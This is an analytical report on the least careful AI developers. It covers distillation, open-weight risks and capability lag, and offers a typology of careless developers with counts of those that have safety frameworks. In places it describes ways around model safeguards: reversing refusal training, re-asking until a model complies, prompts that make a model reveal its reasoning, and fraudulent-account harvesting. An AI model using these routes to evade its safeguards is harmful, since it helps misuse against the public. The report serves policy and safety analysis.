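# What kinds of careless AI developer exist, what can reach them, and which pose the greatest risk

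## Who are the least careful AI developers, and why does it matter what kind they are?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many different tasks, such as writing software and answering chemistry questions, because it was trained on a very large amount of data. A developer trains such a model or substantially modifies one. A deployer offers a model to other people as a service, such as a bank that uses a rented model in its customer chat. A user only runs what others have built. One company can be all three, but the developer makes the decisions that matter most for safety: what the model learns, which requests it refuses, who tests it, and whether outsiders can download it.

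The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that make them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies mostly keep their best models closed, meaning customers send requests through an online interface (an API) but don't get a copy of the model. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose numerical parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter.

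The careless tail is the group of AI developers whose safety practice is weakest, whatever the reason, including those who mean harm. Safety practice means testing, safeguards, security, monitoring and the power to stop a release, as a developer actually carries them out. A safety framework is only the published policy on how the developer tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

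### Why the weakest developer can matter more than the average one

Some harms from AI add up across developers. Suppose ten developers each give medical advice to the same number of patients, with the same error rate. If nine of them halve their errors, total harm falls by 45 per cent, and the tenth developer's indifference harms only its own patients.

Other harms depend on whether a person who wants help can get it from any developer. Suppose the same ten developers each have a model that could write a working attack on a hospital's network. Nine refuse 99 per cent of requests for such an attack, and the tenth refuses none. The average refusal rate is 89 per cent, but an attacker who can choose among the developers will go to the tenth and get help every time, even if the other nine raise their refusal rates to 99.9 per cent.

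Loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop, falls somewhere in between. Any of the ten could have the accident. But if nine developers each run a 0.1 per cent chance of it and the tenth runs a 5 per cent chance, most of the danger comes from one place. (These numbers are invented; only the arithmetic is real.)

People seem to switch between AI models in search of weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, trying to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic says they gave up and switched to an older Anthropic model and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI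 Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports, citing anonymous sources, that two Chinese companies similarly turned to OpenAI's flagship model after Anthropic tightened its defences.

All this holds only if the tenth developer's model is good enough to write the attack. A careless developer with a weak model endangers hardly anyone, so the risk depends heavily on how fast capability reaches the least careful developers, and on whether safety practices reach them with it.

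### How capability spreads

The oldest route is published research. Once a paper explains how to make a model reason better, a competent team elsewhere can try the same thing. Safety knowledge can spread this way too, since researchers publish test methods and companies publish their safety frameworks. This is arguably the best route for spreading safety along with capability. But a developer that reads a paper on monitoring still needs people to do the monitoring and a manager with the authority to cancel a launch.

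Training a model of a given capability is also getting cheaper. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148 and took about an eleventh of the computation to train, by Epoch's estimates. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate "speculative", so the ratio is rough. Cheaper training does not in itself bring testing or security, and it lets in developers too small to have a safety team.

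Open weights are the most direct route, because the recipient gets the finished model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a company can monitor use, filter requests, ban accounts and withdraw a model only while it controls access, so it permanently loses these safeguards when it releases the weights. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the released weights, but anyone who has them can often reverse it easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply without reversing the training, by asking again a few times.

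AISI also lists benefits of open weights. Users can host a model privately without sending data back to the provider, adapt it to special tasks, and build on a base that no provider can change or retire. Some kinds of safety research also need access to the parameters. A careful developer can therefore have good reasons to publish its weights.

Stealing a model's weights would have the same technical result without the owner's consent. The thief would get the model and whatever refusal training it contains, but none of the monitoring around it. Using a stolen API key is different, because the company can cut off access once it notices.

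### Distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that the student acquires some of the teacher's ability. The method is legal in itself, and companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic reserves "illicit distillation" for covert, unauthorised copying on an industrial scale, usually through networks of fake accounts.

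In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of this. It gives the number of exchanges for five of them, counting one request and its answer as one exchange. The daily averages are these totals divided by the number of days.

| Laboratory | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period (2026) | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
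| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The main target was Claude's reasoning, the working-out a model produces before its answer, which is especially useful for training. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write its reasoning into the visible reply, then trained its Qwen models on the transcripts. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, passed off the answers as its own Kimi model's, and kept at least some for training. The other two laboratories were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which allegedly ran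 a resale service for American models behind a shell company.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. The fullest response came from China's commerce ministry the day before Anthropic published, just after three US security agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory. The ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American firms also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations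 on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The figures are hard to verify because only Anthropic can see its traffic, and no independent party has published server logs or training data that would settle the matter. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since cheaper rivals threaten its prices as it prepares to sell shares to the public. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers openly doubted an earlier American claim about that model, pointing to a lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's own technical innovations.

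Anthropic's figures have also changed. In June it told US senators and officials that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. If that count ran to the end of June, July alone would have to account for over 120 million, or nearly 4 million a day, which is more than the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. So either the first count stopped well before the end of June, or Anthropic later attributed traffic to Alibaba that it had missed. Neither would imply bad faith, but the totals are best treated as one company's changing estimates. It seems likely that large-scale copying took place, but how much it contributed to any particular Chinese model is much less clear.

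Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a model distilled from it. It adds that in its own research, such models gained the ability to help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects, but it gives no experimental details for this. The claim about safeguards is plausible because request filters and account bans sit outside the model, so training on the model's answers cannot copy them. A laboratory that collects coding sessions will also collect few refusals for the distilled model to imitate.

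Export law does not block this route either. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Fortune (2026). Technical defences may do more. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its newest defences cut the amount harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, although the reported move to OpenAI's model suggests that some of the demand shifted there.

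### How far behind is everyone else?

The capability lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and a given developer having it. The usual estimate is the age of the newest frontier model that the best open-weight model can match.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. Epoch gives two reasons why the lag may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

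AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cyber capabilities. AISI compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, with older closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models of four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, including one of 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model from just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag appeared to be shrinking. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from October 2026, of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. This makes it harder to assume that the gap is steadily narrowing, though it doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

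Half a year is a fair summary of a fairly narrow result. AISI warns against applying that result to other capabilities, so it gives no lag for biology. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and it does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Most importantly, these figures describe the best open-weight model, not the typical careless developer. A small group that downloads and modifies GLM-5.2 starts with GLM-5.2's lag. The same group might be years behind if it trained a model from scratch, and someone who stole a closed model's weights would have almost no lag.

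### Why "careless" is too coarse a label

Careless AI developers look much the same from outside. They do no serious testing, have weak safeguards, and give nobody the power to stop a release. But they are careless for different reasons, and can be divided into five kinds on that basis.

- An under-resourced developer would do more safety work if it had the money, staff or knowledge.
- A negligent developer could afford standard safety work and leaves it out, without objecting to it in principle.
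- A principled opponent leaves it out because it believes the work mistaken or harmful.
- A criminal actor builds, alters or uses AI for unlawful gain or harm.
- A state programme with divergent goals works for a government whose aims, such as military speed or repression, override safety.

A remedy that works on one kind of careless developer can be useless on another. Free testing tools help a developer that lacks them, but do little for one that has the money for testing and no reason to spend it. A criminal could even use the tools to check that a model's safeguards are gone. Fines may make a negligent company more careful, but they have little effect on a foreign army.

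Z.ai shows how hard it can be to tell why a developer is careless. Safeguards largely failed to impede AISI's tests of recent open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, which is small for a company training models near the frontier and might suggest that it lacks the means for safety work. But CAISI also puts its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion, which suggests that it could raise the money if it wanted to. Its managers may instead have decided that open release is worth the loss of control over misuse. The US advisory adds that the alleged distillation happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, but this does not mean that the government directed it. A grant for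 safety staff would make sense if Z.ai lacks money, but would mainly benefit its shareholders if Z.ai could raise the money itself.

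## How can the kinds be told apart?

A sorting procedure can split the question of why a developer is careless into four smaller questions. It covers developers, not users, and applies when standard safety work is missing. "Standard" means what careful developers do for models of similar capability, so a student who trains a small model to recognise birdsong and never checks it for hacking skills has not skipped any standard work.

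### Four questions in order

1. Does the developer act for a state whose aims override safety? If so, it is a state programme with divergent goals. Both halves of the question matter. A state university that skips testing because it has no testers does not qualify, and nor does a company that happens to have a ministry among its customers.
2. If not, is its purpose criminal? If so, it is a criminal actor. Breaking a law is not enough. A company that misses a legal deadline for a safety report has broken the law, but it does not build models in order to break it.
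3. If not, does it reject the safety work on principle? If so, it is a principled opponent. The test is whether it would still refuse if the work cost nothing and delayed nothing.
4. If not, could it afford the work? If so, it is negligent, and otherwise it is under-resourced. "Afford" covers staff and knowledge as well as money, and includes money the developer could reasonably raise.

The order decides which kind a developer counts as when it fits more than one. Hackers who steal on a government's orders are both criminals and a state programme, but they count as a state programme because the government directs and protects them. A fraud ring that is short of money counts as criminal rather than under-resourced, because nobody would want to fund it. Principled opposition comes before lack of money because more money would not change what a principled opponent does.

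A developer that has no money for safety work, and would not do the work even if it had the money, fits these categories badly. Under the fourth question, it counts as under-resourced, although an under-resourced developer is supposed to want to do more. Nobody can tell the two apart until somebody offers help. Once free help is available, the developer can afford the work, so if it turns the help down, the answer to the fourth question changes and it counts as negligent.

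The word "criminal" causes a different problem, because laws and morals vary. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, points out that people in the West might consider an AI system malevolent if the Islamic State built it to enforce Sharia law, and that the Islamic State might think the same of a Western system built to enforce liberal democracy. A government could also call dissidents criminal for training a model that evades its censors. It seems safest to reserve the label for purposes that are crimes almost everywhere, such as fraud, extortion and mass murder.

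### Five invented cases

Four researchers at a public hospital adapt an open-weight model to draft advice for patients. They spend a week checking its medical answers, then release it with no security review and no test for misuse. They have asked two larger laboratories for help but had no reply. They count as under-resourced because they skipped the testing for lack of money, not because of pressure from a ministry, a criminal purpose or an objection to testing.

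A software company with $400 million in the bank builds a coding model that can find security holes. Its managers plan six weeks of testing, then cut it to three days when a competitor announces a launch date. The company is negligent rather than opposed to testing in principle.

Two people download a model, train it to stop refusing requests, and rent it to fraudsters for $90 a month. They also publish an essay about freedom of information. The essay may be sincere, but they are still criminal actors because the question about criminal purpose comes before the question about principle.

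The next case is borderline. A start-up's founder has argued for years that refusals are censorship, and the company's models refuse nothing. The founder gives the same reason for having no security staff, but securing a server doesn't censor anyone. The company is therefore a principled opponent of refusals but simply negligent about security. If it needs a single label, it should be the one that fits the more dangerous omission. If the company gives its weights away, theft is less of a concern, so "principled opponent" fits better. If it keeps a very capable model closed, the missing security could matter more.

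The last case, a private company writing targeting software for a defence ministry that supplies four fifths of its revenue, is harder to classify. The contract sets a six-month deadline and doesn't mention testing, and the company does no testing. If the company asked for two more months to run tests and the ministry refused, the state's aims overrode safety, and this is a state programme. If the company never asked, and the ministry would have agreed, the company is negligent. The answer depends on conversations that are probably secret, so an outsider should list both possibilities and leave the case undecided.

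### Earlier typologies of AI risk

Most earlier typologies sort risks or AI systems, not developers. Yampolskiy sorts dangerous systems into eight pathways, according to whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and what caused it: intent, a mistake, the system's surroundings (such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit) or changes the system made to itself. The timing is useful for open-weight models, because somebody else can later modify a careful developer's model and make it dangerous. The person who modified it is then the developer to classify. But the scheme puts everyone who means no harm under "by mistake", whether they lacked money, cut corners or dismissed the risk.

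Yampolskiy was more concerned about malice. He argued that a deliberately malevolent system is the most dangerous type because its designer can include every other kind of unsafe feature. His argument is about how bad one such system could be. It doesn't show that malicious people can build capable systems, or that many of them try.

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of builder who might create malevolent AI on purpose. Two of them, militaries and governments, are what this report calls state programmes. Another seven would nearly always be criminal actors: corporations that use illegal means to gain a monopoly, villains who want to take over the world, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, suicidal people, psychopaths and ordinary criminals. Unethical safety researchers, who might build a dangerous system to justify their own funding, are committing a sort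 of fraud. The last kind, "AI Risk Deniers", ignore caution in order to demonstrate that AI is harmless. They are principled opponents, and they look odd on a list of malicious builders because they expect no harm.

The list omits developers who are merely poor or inattentive, because the paper is about malice. Pistono and Yampolskiy do acknowledge such people elsewhere, saying that "ill-informed but not purposefully malevolent" designers might, for example, connect an untested system straight to the internet.

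Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, come closest to the procedure above. They sort harms on the scale of a whole society according to who was accountable, with five questions in a fixed order:

1. Was one unified group, such as a company, primarily accountable for creating the AI? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
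3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, they showed willful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a government? If not, this is criminal weaponization, and if so, it is state weaponization.

None of the six types in *TASRA* is meant for an under-resourced developer. *TASRA* illustrates willful indifference with a story about a company that gains users by causing them to create problems for each other that only its tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds a convenient time to change its profitable strategy. A poor laboratory that knew its model was risky and released it anyway would get the same label, though it has little in common with this company.

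Principled opponents of safety work don't have their own type either. Those who believe AI is harmless fall under "worse than expected", alongside companies that took care and made an honest mistake. Those who acknowledge some risk but think safety work would do more damage fall under "willful indifference", even though they aren't indifferent.

The two procedures also treat governments differently. Critch and Russell ask about governments last, and only if somebody intended harm. An army that rushes an untested logistics system into service without intending harm would therefore fall under willful indifference. Asking about the state first puts the army among the state programmes. This seems better for sorting developers, because the government's hurry explains the missing tests whether or not it intends harm.

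But Critch and Russell cover a danger that the four questions miss. Their example of diffusion of responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and the US stock market lost over $1 trillion in value in minutes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which contains an earlier decision tree, gives an invented example. Group A deploys a powerful system that lacks one key ability, Group B publishes an algorithm, and the system learns the missing ability from it. Open weights make similar combinations easy. One developer can publish a model, a second can remove its refusals, and a third can connect it to hacking tools. The four questions classify each developer separately, so no label describes the danger the three create together.

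ARCHES also considers people who knowingly release an AI system that humanity could neither stop nor survive, and gives three possible reasons: indifference, malice and confusion. Confusion means that "morally confusing arguments" have won over developers who would normally care about human welfare. This is the closest category in earlier work to the principled opponent. But it assumes that someone has misled the developer, whereas a principled opponent may have thought the matter through, or may even be right about a particular safety measure.

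The five kinds are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Critch and Russell warn that a typology can cover every case without being useful. For example, sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case.

Some later work describes each risk along several dimensions. *The AI risk repository* (2024) records whether a human or an AI causes each risk in a large database, and whether the cause is intentional. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven dimensions, including "competency", which refers to the model's competence and not the developer's. Intent helps identify criminals, but it groups the poor, the negligent and the opposed together under "unintentional". Scores for money, belief and state direction would describe a mixed case better than one label does,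 but somebody choosing between a grant and a fine would still have to decide which score matters most. A reasonable compromise is to keep the single label and record the next-best one alongside it.

### What regulators and treaty scholars found

Robert Kagan and John Scholz (1984) interviewed American regulators and managers of the companies they inspected, and identified three explanations for why companies break rules. An amoral calculator breaks a rule when doing so is profitable. A political citizen generally obeys, but breaks rules it thinks unreasonable. An organizationally incompetent firm intends to obey but is too badly run to do so. These correspond fairly well to negligent developers, principled opponents and under-resourced developers. The match is encouraging because the interviews were about factories, nursing homes and oil refineries, not AI.

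Incompetence isn't the same as poverty, since a rich company can be badly organised. *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz 1997) gives some evidence that the distinction matters. Safety in American workplaces improved after inspectors imposed penalties, but the size of the penalty made little difference. Scholz's explanation is that the inspections made managers notice hazards they had overlooked. Busy managers choose familiar options that seem good enough, and they are especially likely to miss dangers that rarely give warning signs, such as rare but very damaging accidents. A catastrophic AI accident would be an extreme example.

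A wealthy developer with no safety testing may have weighed the cost and decided against it, or its managers may never have thought about it properly. It counts as negligent under the four questions in both cases. A specific written warning can help tell the two cases apart. If the managers read it and the developer still changes nothing, inattention is no longer a good excuse.

Treaty scholars have a similar dispute about ability and will. Chayes and Chayes, in *On compliance*, argued that states rarely break treaties deliberately. More often, the wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the required changes take longer than expected. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that good compliance proves less than it seems to, because states tend to sign treaties that require only small departures from what they would have done anyway. They argued that deeper cooperation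 gives states more reason to cheat and so needs more enforcement.

The main question is what the state would have done without the treaty, and the same question applies to AI developers. A developer that keeps a promise to publish a short safety policy has shown very little about its will, because the promise was easy to keep. Keeping a promise to delay a profitable release after a bad test result would show much more. Chayes and Chayes's point about ambiguity also applies, because if nobody has said clearly which tests a developer should run, a missing test may be a misunderstanding. That is another reason to ask for the work in writing before choosing a label.

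The table shows where each of the five kinds would fall in the three typologies that say most about builders or firms.

| Kind | Pistono and Yampolskiy | Critch and Russell | Kagan and Scholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-resourced developer | Absent | No type of its own | Organizationally incompetent, in part |
| Negligent developer | Absent | Usually willful indifference | Amoral calculator or organizationally incompetent |
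| Principled opponent | AI risk deniers | No type of its own | Political citizen |
| Criminal actor | Most of the list | Criminal weaponization | Absent |
| State programme with divergent goals | Militaries and governments | State weaponization, if it intends harm | Absent |

### Sorting developers from outside

A missing safety report is the most visible sign of carelessness, but it is nearly useless for telling the kinds of developer apart. An under-resourced developer has nobody to write one, a negligent developer doesn't bother, and a principled opponent refuses. Criminals have no reason to publish one, and a state programme would keep it secret. A careful developer might also test thoroughly and publish nothing.

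Refusing free testing could be much stronger evidence of negligence than failing to publish a report. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer is equally likely to be under-resourced or negligent, and that 90 per cent of under-resourced developers and 80 per cent of negligent ones publish no report. Finding no report then lowers the chance that this developer is negligent from 50 to 47 per cent. Now suppose that 10 per cent of under-resourced developers and 60 per cent of negligent ones would turn down an offer of free testing. If this developer turns it down, the chance that it is negligent rises from 50 to 86 per cent.

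The next table sets out what one would expect to see from each kind. The entries follow from the definitions and are not findings.

| Kind | Budget | Reaction to free help | Stated reasons | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-resourced developer | Small | Accepts it and acts on the results | Lack of money, staff or knowledge | Little |
| Negligent developer | Ample, with little for safety | Declines, or ignores the results | Vague or changing | Hides missing tests and bad results |
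| Principled opponent | Any size | Declines even at no cost | Detailed, public and long-standing | Little, and may advertise the omission |
| Criminal actor | Usually unknown | Avoids contact or misuses the tools | None, or a cover story | Hides names and customers |
| State programme with divergent goals | Often secret | Turns outsiders away | National security | May hide the whole project |

Budgets are useful when outsiders can see them, but a private company need not reveal what it spends on safety. Known figures can also give conflicting evidence of a company's means, as Z.ai's modest revenue and huge market value do. It may help to compare safety spending with other spending. A developer that pays $50 million for the computing to train a model can presumably afford $500,000 to test it. But even a wealthy company may be unable to hire any safety researchers for a year or two if its country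 has few of them.

Offering free help is probably the best test, because it removes most of the burden on the developer, though rarely all of it. Testing still takes staff time, can expose trade secrets, and leaves a record that could be awkward in court. A Chinese company might also refuse an American agency's help but accept the same help from a Chinese institute. Accepting help proves little by itself. Scholz cites Stephen Calkins's warning that recalcitrant corporations will set up sham compliance programmes to reduce their legal liability. The developer's response to a bad test result is more informative, especially if fixing the problem means delaying a release.

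Stated reasons are weaker evidence, even when people believe them. In The Regulatory Review's *Self-Deception and Regulatory Compliance*, Georgetown law professor Donald Langevoort describes a widespread view at Enron, an energy company notorious for its accounting scandal, that accounting standards had become archaic and mindless. Sly ways around the standards could then seem morally neutral or even good. Similarly, an AI company could first cut testing to save money and later come to believe that testing is pointless.

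Langevoort also cites research finding that American companies with Republican-leaning executives faced more charges of environmental and employment violations, while those with Democratic-leaning executives were more prone to financial misreporting and intellectual property claims. The effects were not large, but they suggest that beliefs influence which rules a company neglects. If so, principle and self-interest may be hard to separate even with full access to a company's files. A principle is more believable if the developer held it before having anything to gain from it and keeps to it when customers leave.

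Concealment also has to be interpreted with caution. Scholz notes that companies can exaggerate their improvements and disguise how far they fall short, but careful developers keep secrets too, since publishing the details of a security system helps thieves. It is more suspicious when a developer hides that it ran no tests.

The procedure begins with state programmes and criminals, who have the most to hide. An outsider will therefore often have to gather evidence in the opposite order, starting with budgets and offers of help, and may never learn for certain whether a state is involved. Without a firm answer, the label should stay provisional.

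Labels also go out of date. A start-up that raises $200 million can no longer say it cannot afford testing, and a company can become part of a state programme when a ministry takes over its work. An official who regulated Californian nursing homes told Kagan and Scholz that a home could go from good to bad in a couple of weeks if its staff changed. An AI developer could change as quickly if its safety team resigned.

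People also use these labels to serve their own interests. In the dispute over distillation, American companies have a commercial interest in presenting their Chinese rivals as thieves or arms of the state, while Chinese officials have an interest in presenting the same conduct as normal business. A developer that calls itself "under-resourced" may attract grants, and one that calls itself "principled" may attract admirers, but hardly any developer will call itself negligent. Observers should therefore want more evidence when a developer gives itself a flattering label or a rival gives it a damaging one.

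## How many developers are there, and how many lack the means for safety work?

About five developers work at the frontier, another 10 to 20 are probably within a year of it, and perhaps 10,000 to 40,000 adapt models that others have trained. The frontier figure is fairly solid, but the adapter figure is little better than a guess. Almost all the developers that lack the means for safety work are adapters, so their number is a guess too.

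### Developers at the frontier

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five of the world's top frontier developers. Epoch chose these five to study and doesn't claim they are the only ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar picture. It counts 95 notable models from 2025, more than half of them made by five companies: OpenAI (19), Google (12), Alibaba (11), Anthropic (7) and xAI (5).

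Epoch, which supplies the data, calls a model "notable" if it judges the model to be a technical advance, historically significant or highly cited. Its staff choose the models by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the result isn't a census. The count also favours companies that release many models over those that release a few very good ones, so Alibaba's 11 models don't show that it is ahead of Anthropic.

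### Developers within about a year of it

Nobody can test every model, so researchers often use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for capability. Epoch AI searched company announcements, leaderboards and popular downloads for models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The EU uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". By mid-2025 Epoch had found 33 models that met the threshold, and its table shows that they came from 12 developers. It couldn't rule out that another 22 models met it too.

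This is a poor measure of who is close to the frontier today. The list goes back to GPT-4, which is more than three years old, so some of the 12 may have fallen well behind. It includes no model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, although Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained with far less computation, later came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's own index. Some entries are also doubtful. When Epoch infers computation from a model's test scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch based its estimate for a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, on the model's size and training data, but it calls that estimate low-precision, and the figure is only 10% above the threshold.

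Stanford HAI names 20 organisations with notable models in 2025: 15 companies, four universities and one non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI. Epoch's list adds four companies (Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Mistral), for a total of 19. Subtracting the five or so at the frontier leaves about 14. Some of those are probably more than a year behind, while others that belong in the group, such as Xiaomi, appear on neither list, so a range of 10 to 20 seems fair. Any secret projects would be additional, since Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that its coverage depends on what developers make public.

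### Developers who adapt existing models

An adapter takes a finished open-weight model and trains it further on new data, which researchers call fine-tuning. Many adapters publish the result on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the site had over 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Stanford HAI says that uploads to the site have tripled since 2023.

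These figures count models, not developers. One hobbyist can upload fifty compressed copies of the same model, while a hospital that adapts a model for its own wards may upload nothing. Assuming the average developer on Hugging Face has published five text models, 200,000 models imply 40,000 developers. Assuming an average of 20, they imply 10,000.

Stanford HAI also counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. That number is much too high to use as a count of developers, since writing a program that sends questions to somebody else's model doesn't make someone a developer.

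| Group | Rough number | What the number measures | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | About 5 | Companies whose computing Epoch AI tracks, checked against notable models in 2025 | Epoch picked the companies |
| Within about a year | 10 to 20 | Companies with a notable model in 2025 or a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Secret projects, and old models that still count |
| Adapters | 10,000 to 40,000 | Text models on Hugging Face, divided by an assumed 5 to 20 per developer | Private models, and copies that change nothing important |

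The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, counted 45 projects in 2017 and 72 in 2020 that were trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Most of the projects in the 2017 inventory were not active on safety. Neither count is comparable with today's figures, because the institute counted projects by their goals, however weak their software was, and few people were adapting large public models at the time.

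### Twelve companies with a safety framework

Far fewer developers have published a safety framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of them called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In late 2025 the list included twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of these frameworks and still counted twelve companies in September 2026.

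*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025. It then apparently stopped growing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which already had frameworks, published or updated fuller ones as American and European legal deadlines approached. So the recent change has been more in large companies developing their frameworks than in new companies adopting them.

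Only six companies are on both METR's list of twelve companies with frameworks and Epoch's list of the twelve that had trained the largest models by mid-2025: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu (Z.ai) had trained models above the threshold, by Epoch's estimates, but were not among METR's twelve. Cohere and Magic, which are much smaller than Huawei or ByteDance, had published frameworks but had no model on Epoch's list.

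Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu had promised to publish a safety framework under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR listed 01.AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute as other signatories that still lacked one. Two more signatories had partly complied. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

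A company missing from the list may still have a framework. Mistral has reportedly joined the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to maintain a framework and send it to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral could have an unpublished one. Definitions also vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists Z.ai as having a published safety or trust framework, whereas METR counts only frameworks for severe risks.

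Having a framework doesn't prove much either. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. An AI model did the first round of coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentage may be off, but the trend towards weaker commitments is fairly clear. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that a company that adopted every leading practice of the twelve would score only 54 per cent.

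The law does little to make poorer developers adopt frameworks. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), California requires a framework only from companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must still publish transparency reports. Of the 33 models in Epoch's list, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, although Epoch gives no figure for several others. The thresholds leave nearly every under-resourced developer outside the law, though they seem a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork.

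### Who lacks the means

None of these counts shows why a developer skipped a test, so a first guess at which developers lack resources has to be based on the type of organisation. That guess is more reliable for some types than for others.

University groups can most clearly claim to lack the means for safety work. They used to make many of the leading models, and Tsinghua and Stanford each produced 26 notable ones between 2014 and 2025. Stanford HAI counted 87 notable models from industry in 2025, five from collaborations between academia and industry, and only one from academia alone. Most university groups now study or adapt models that companies have trained. They may have excellent computer scientists but nobody who knows how to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

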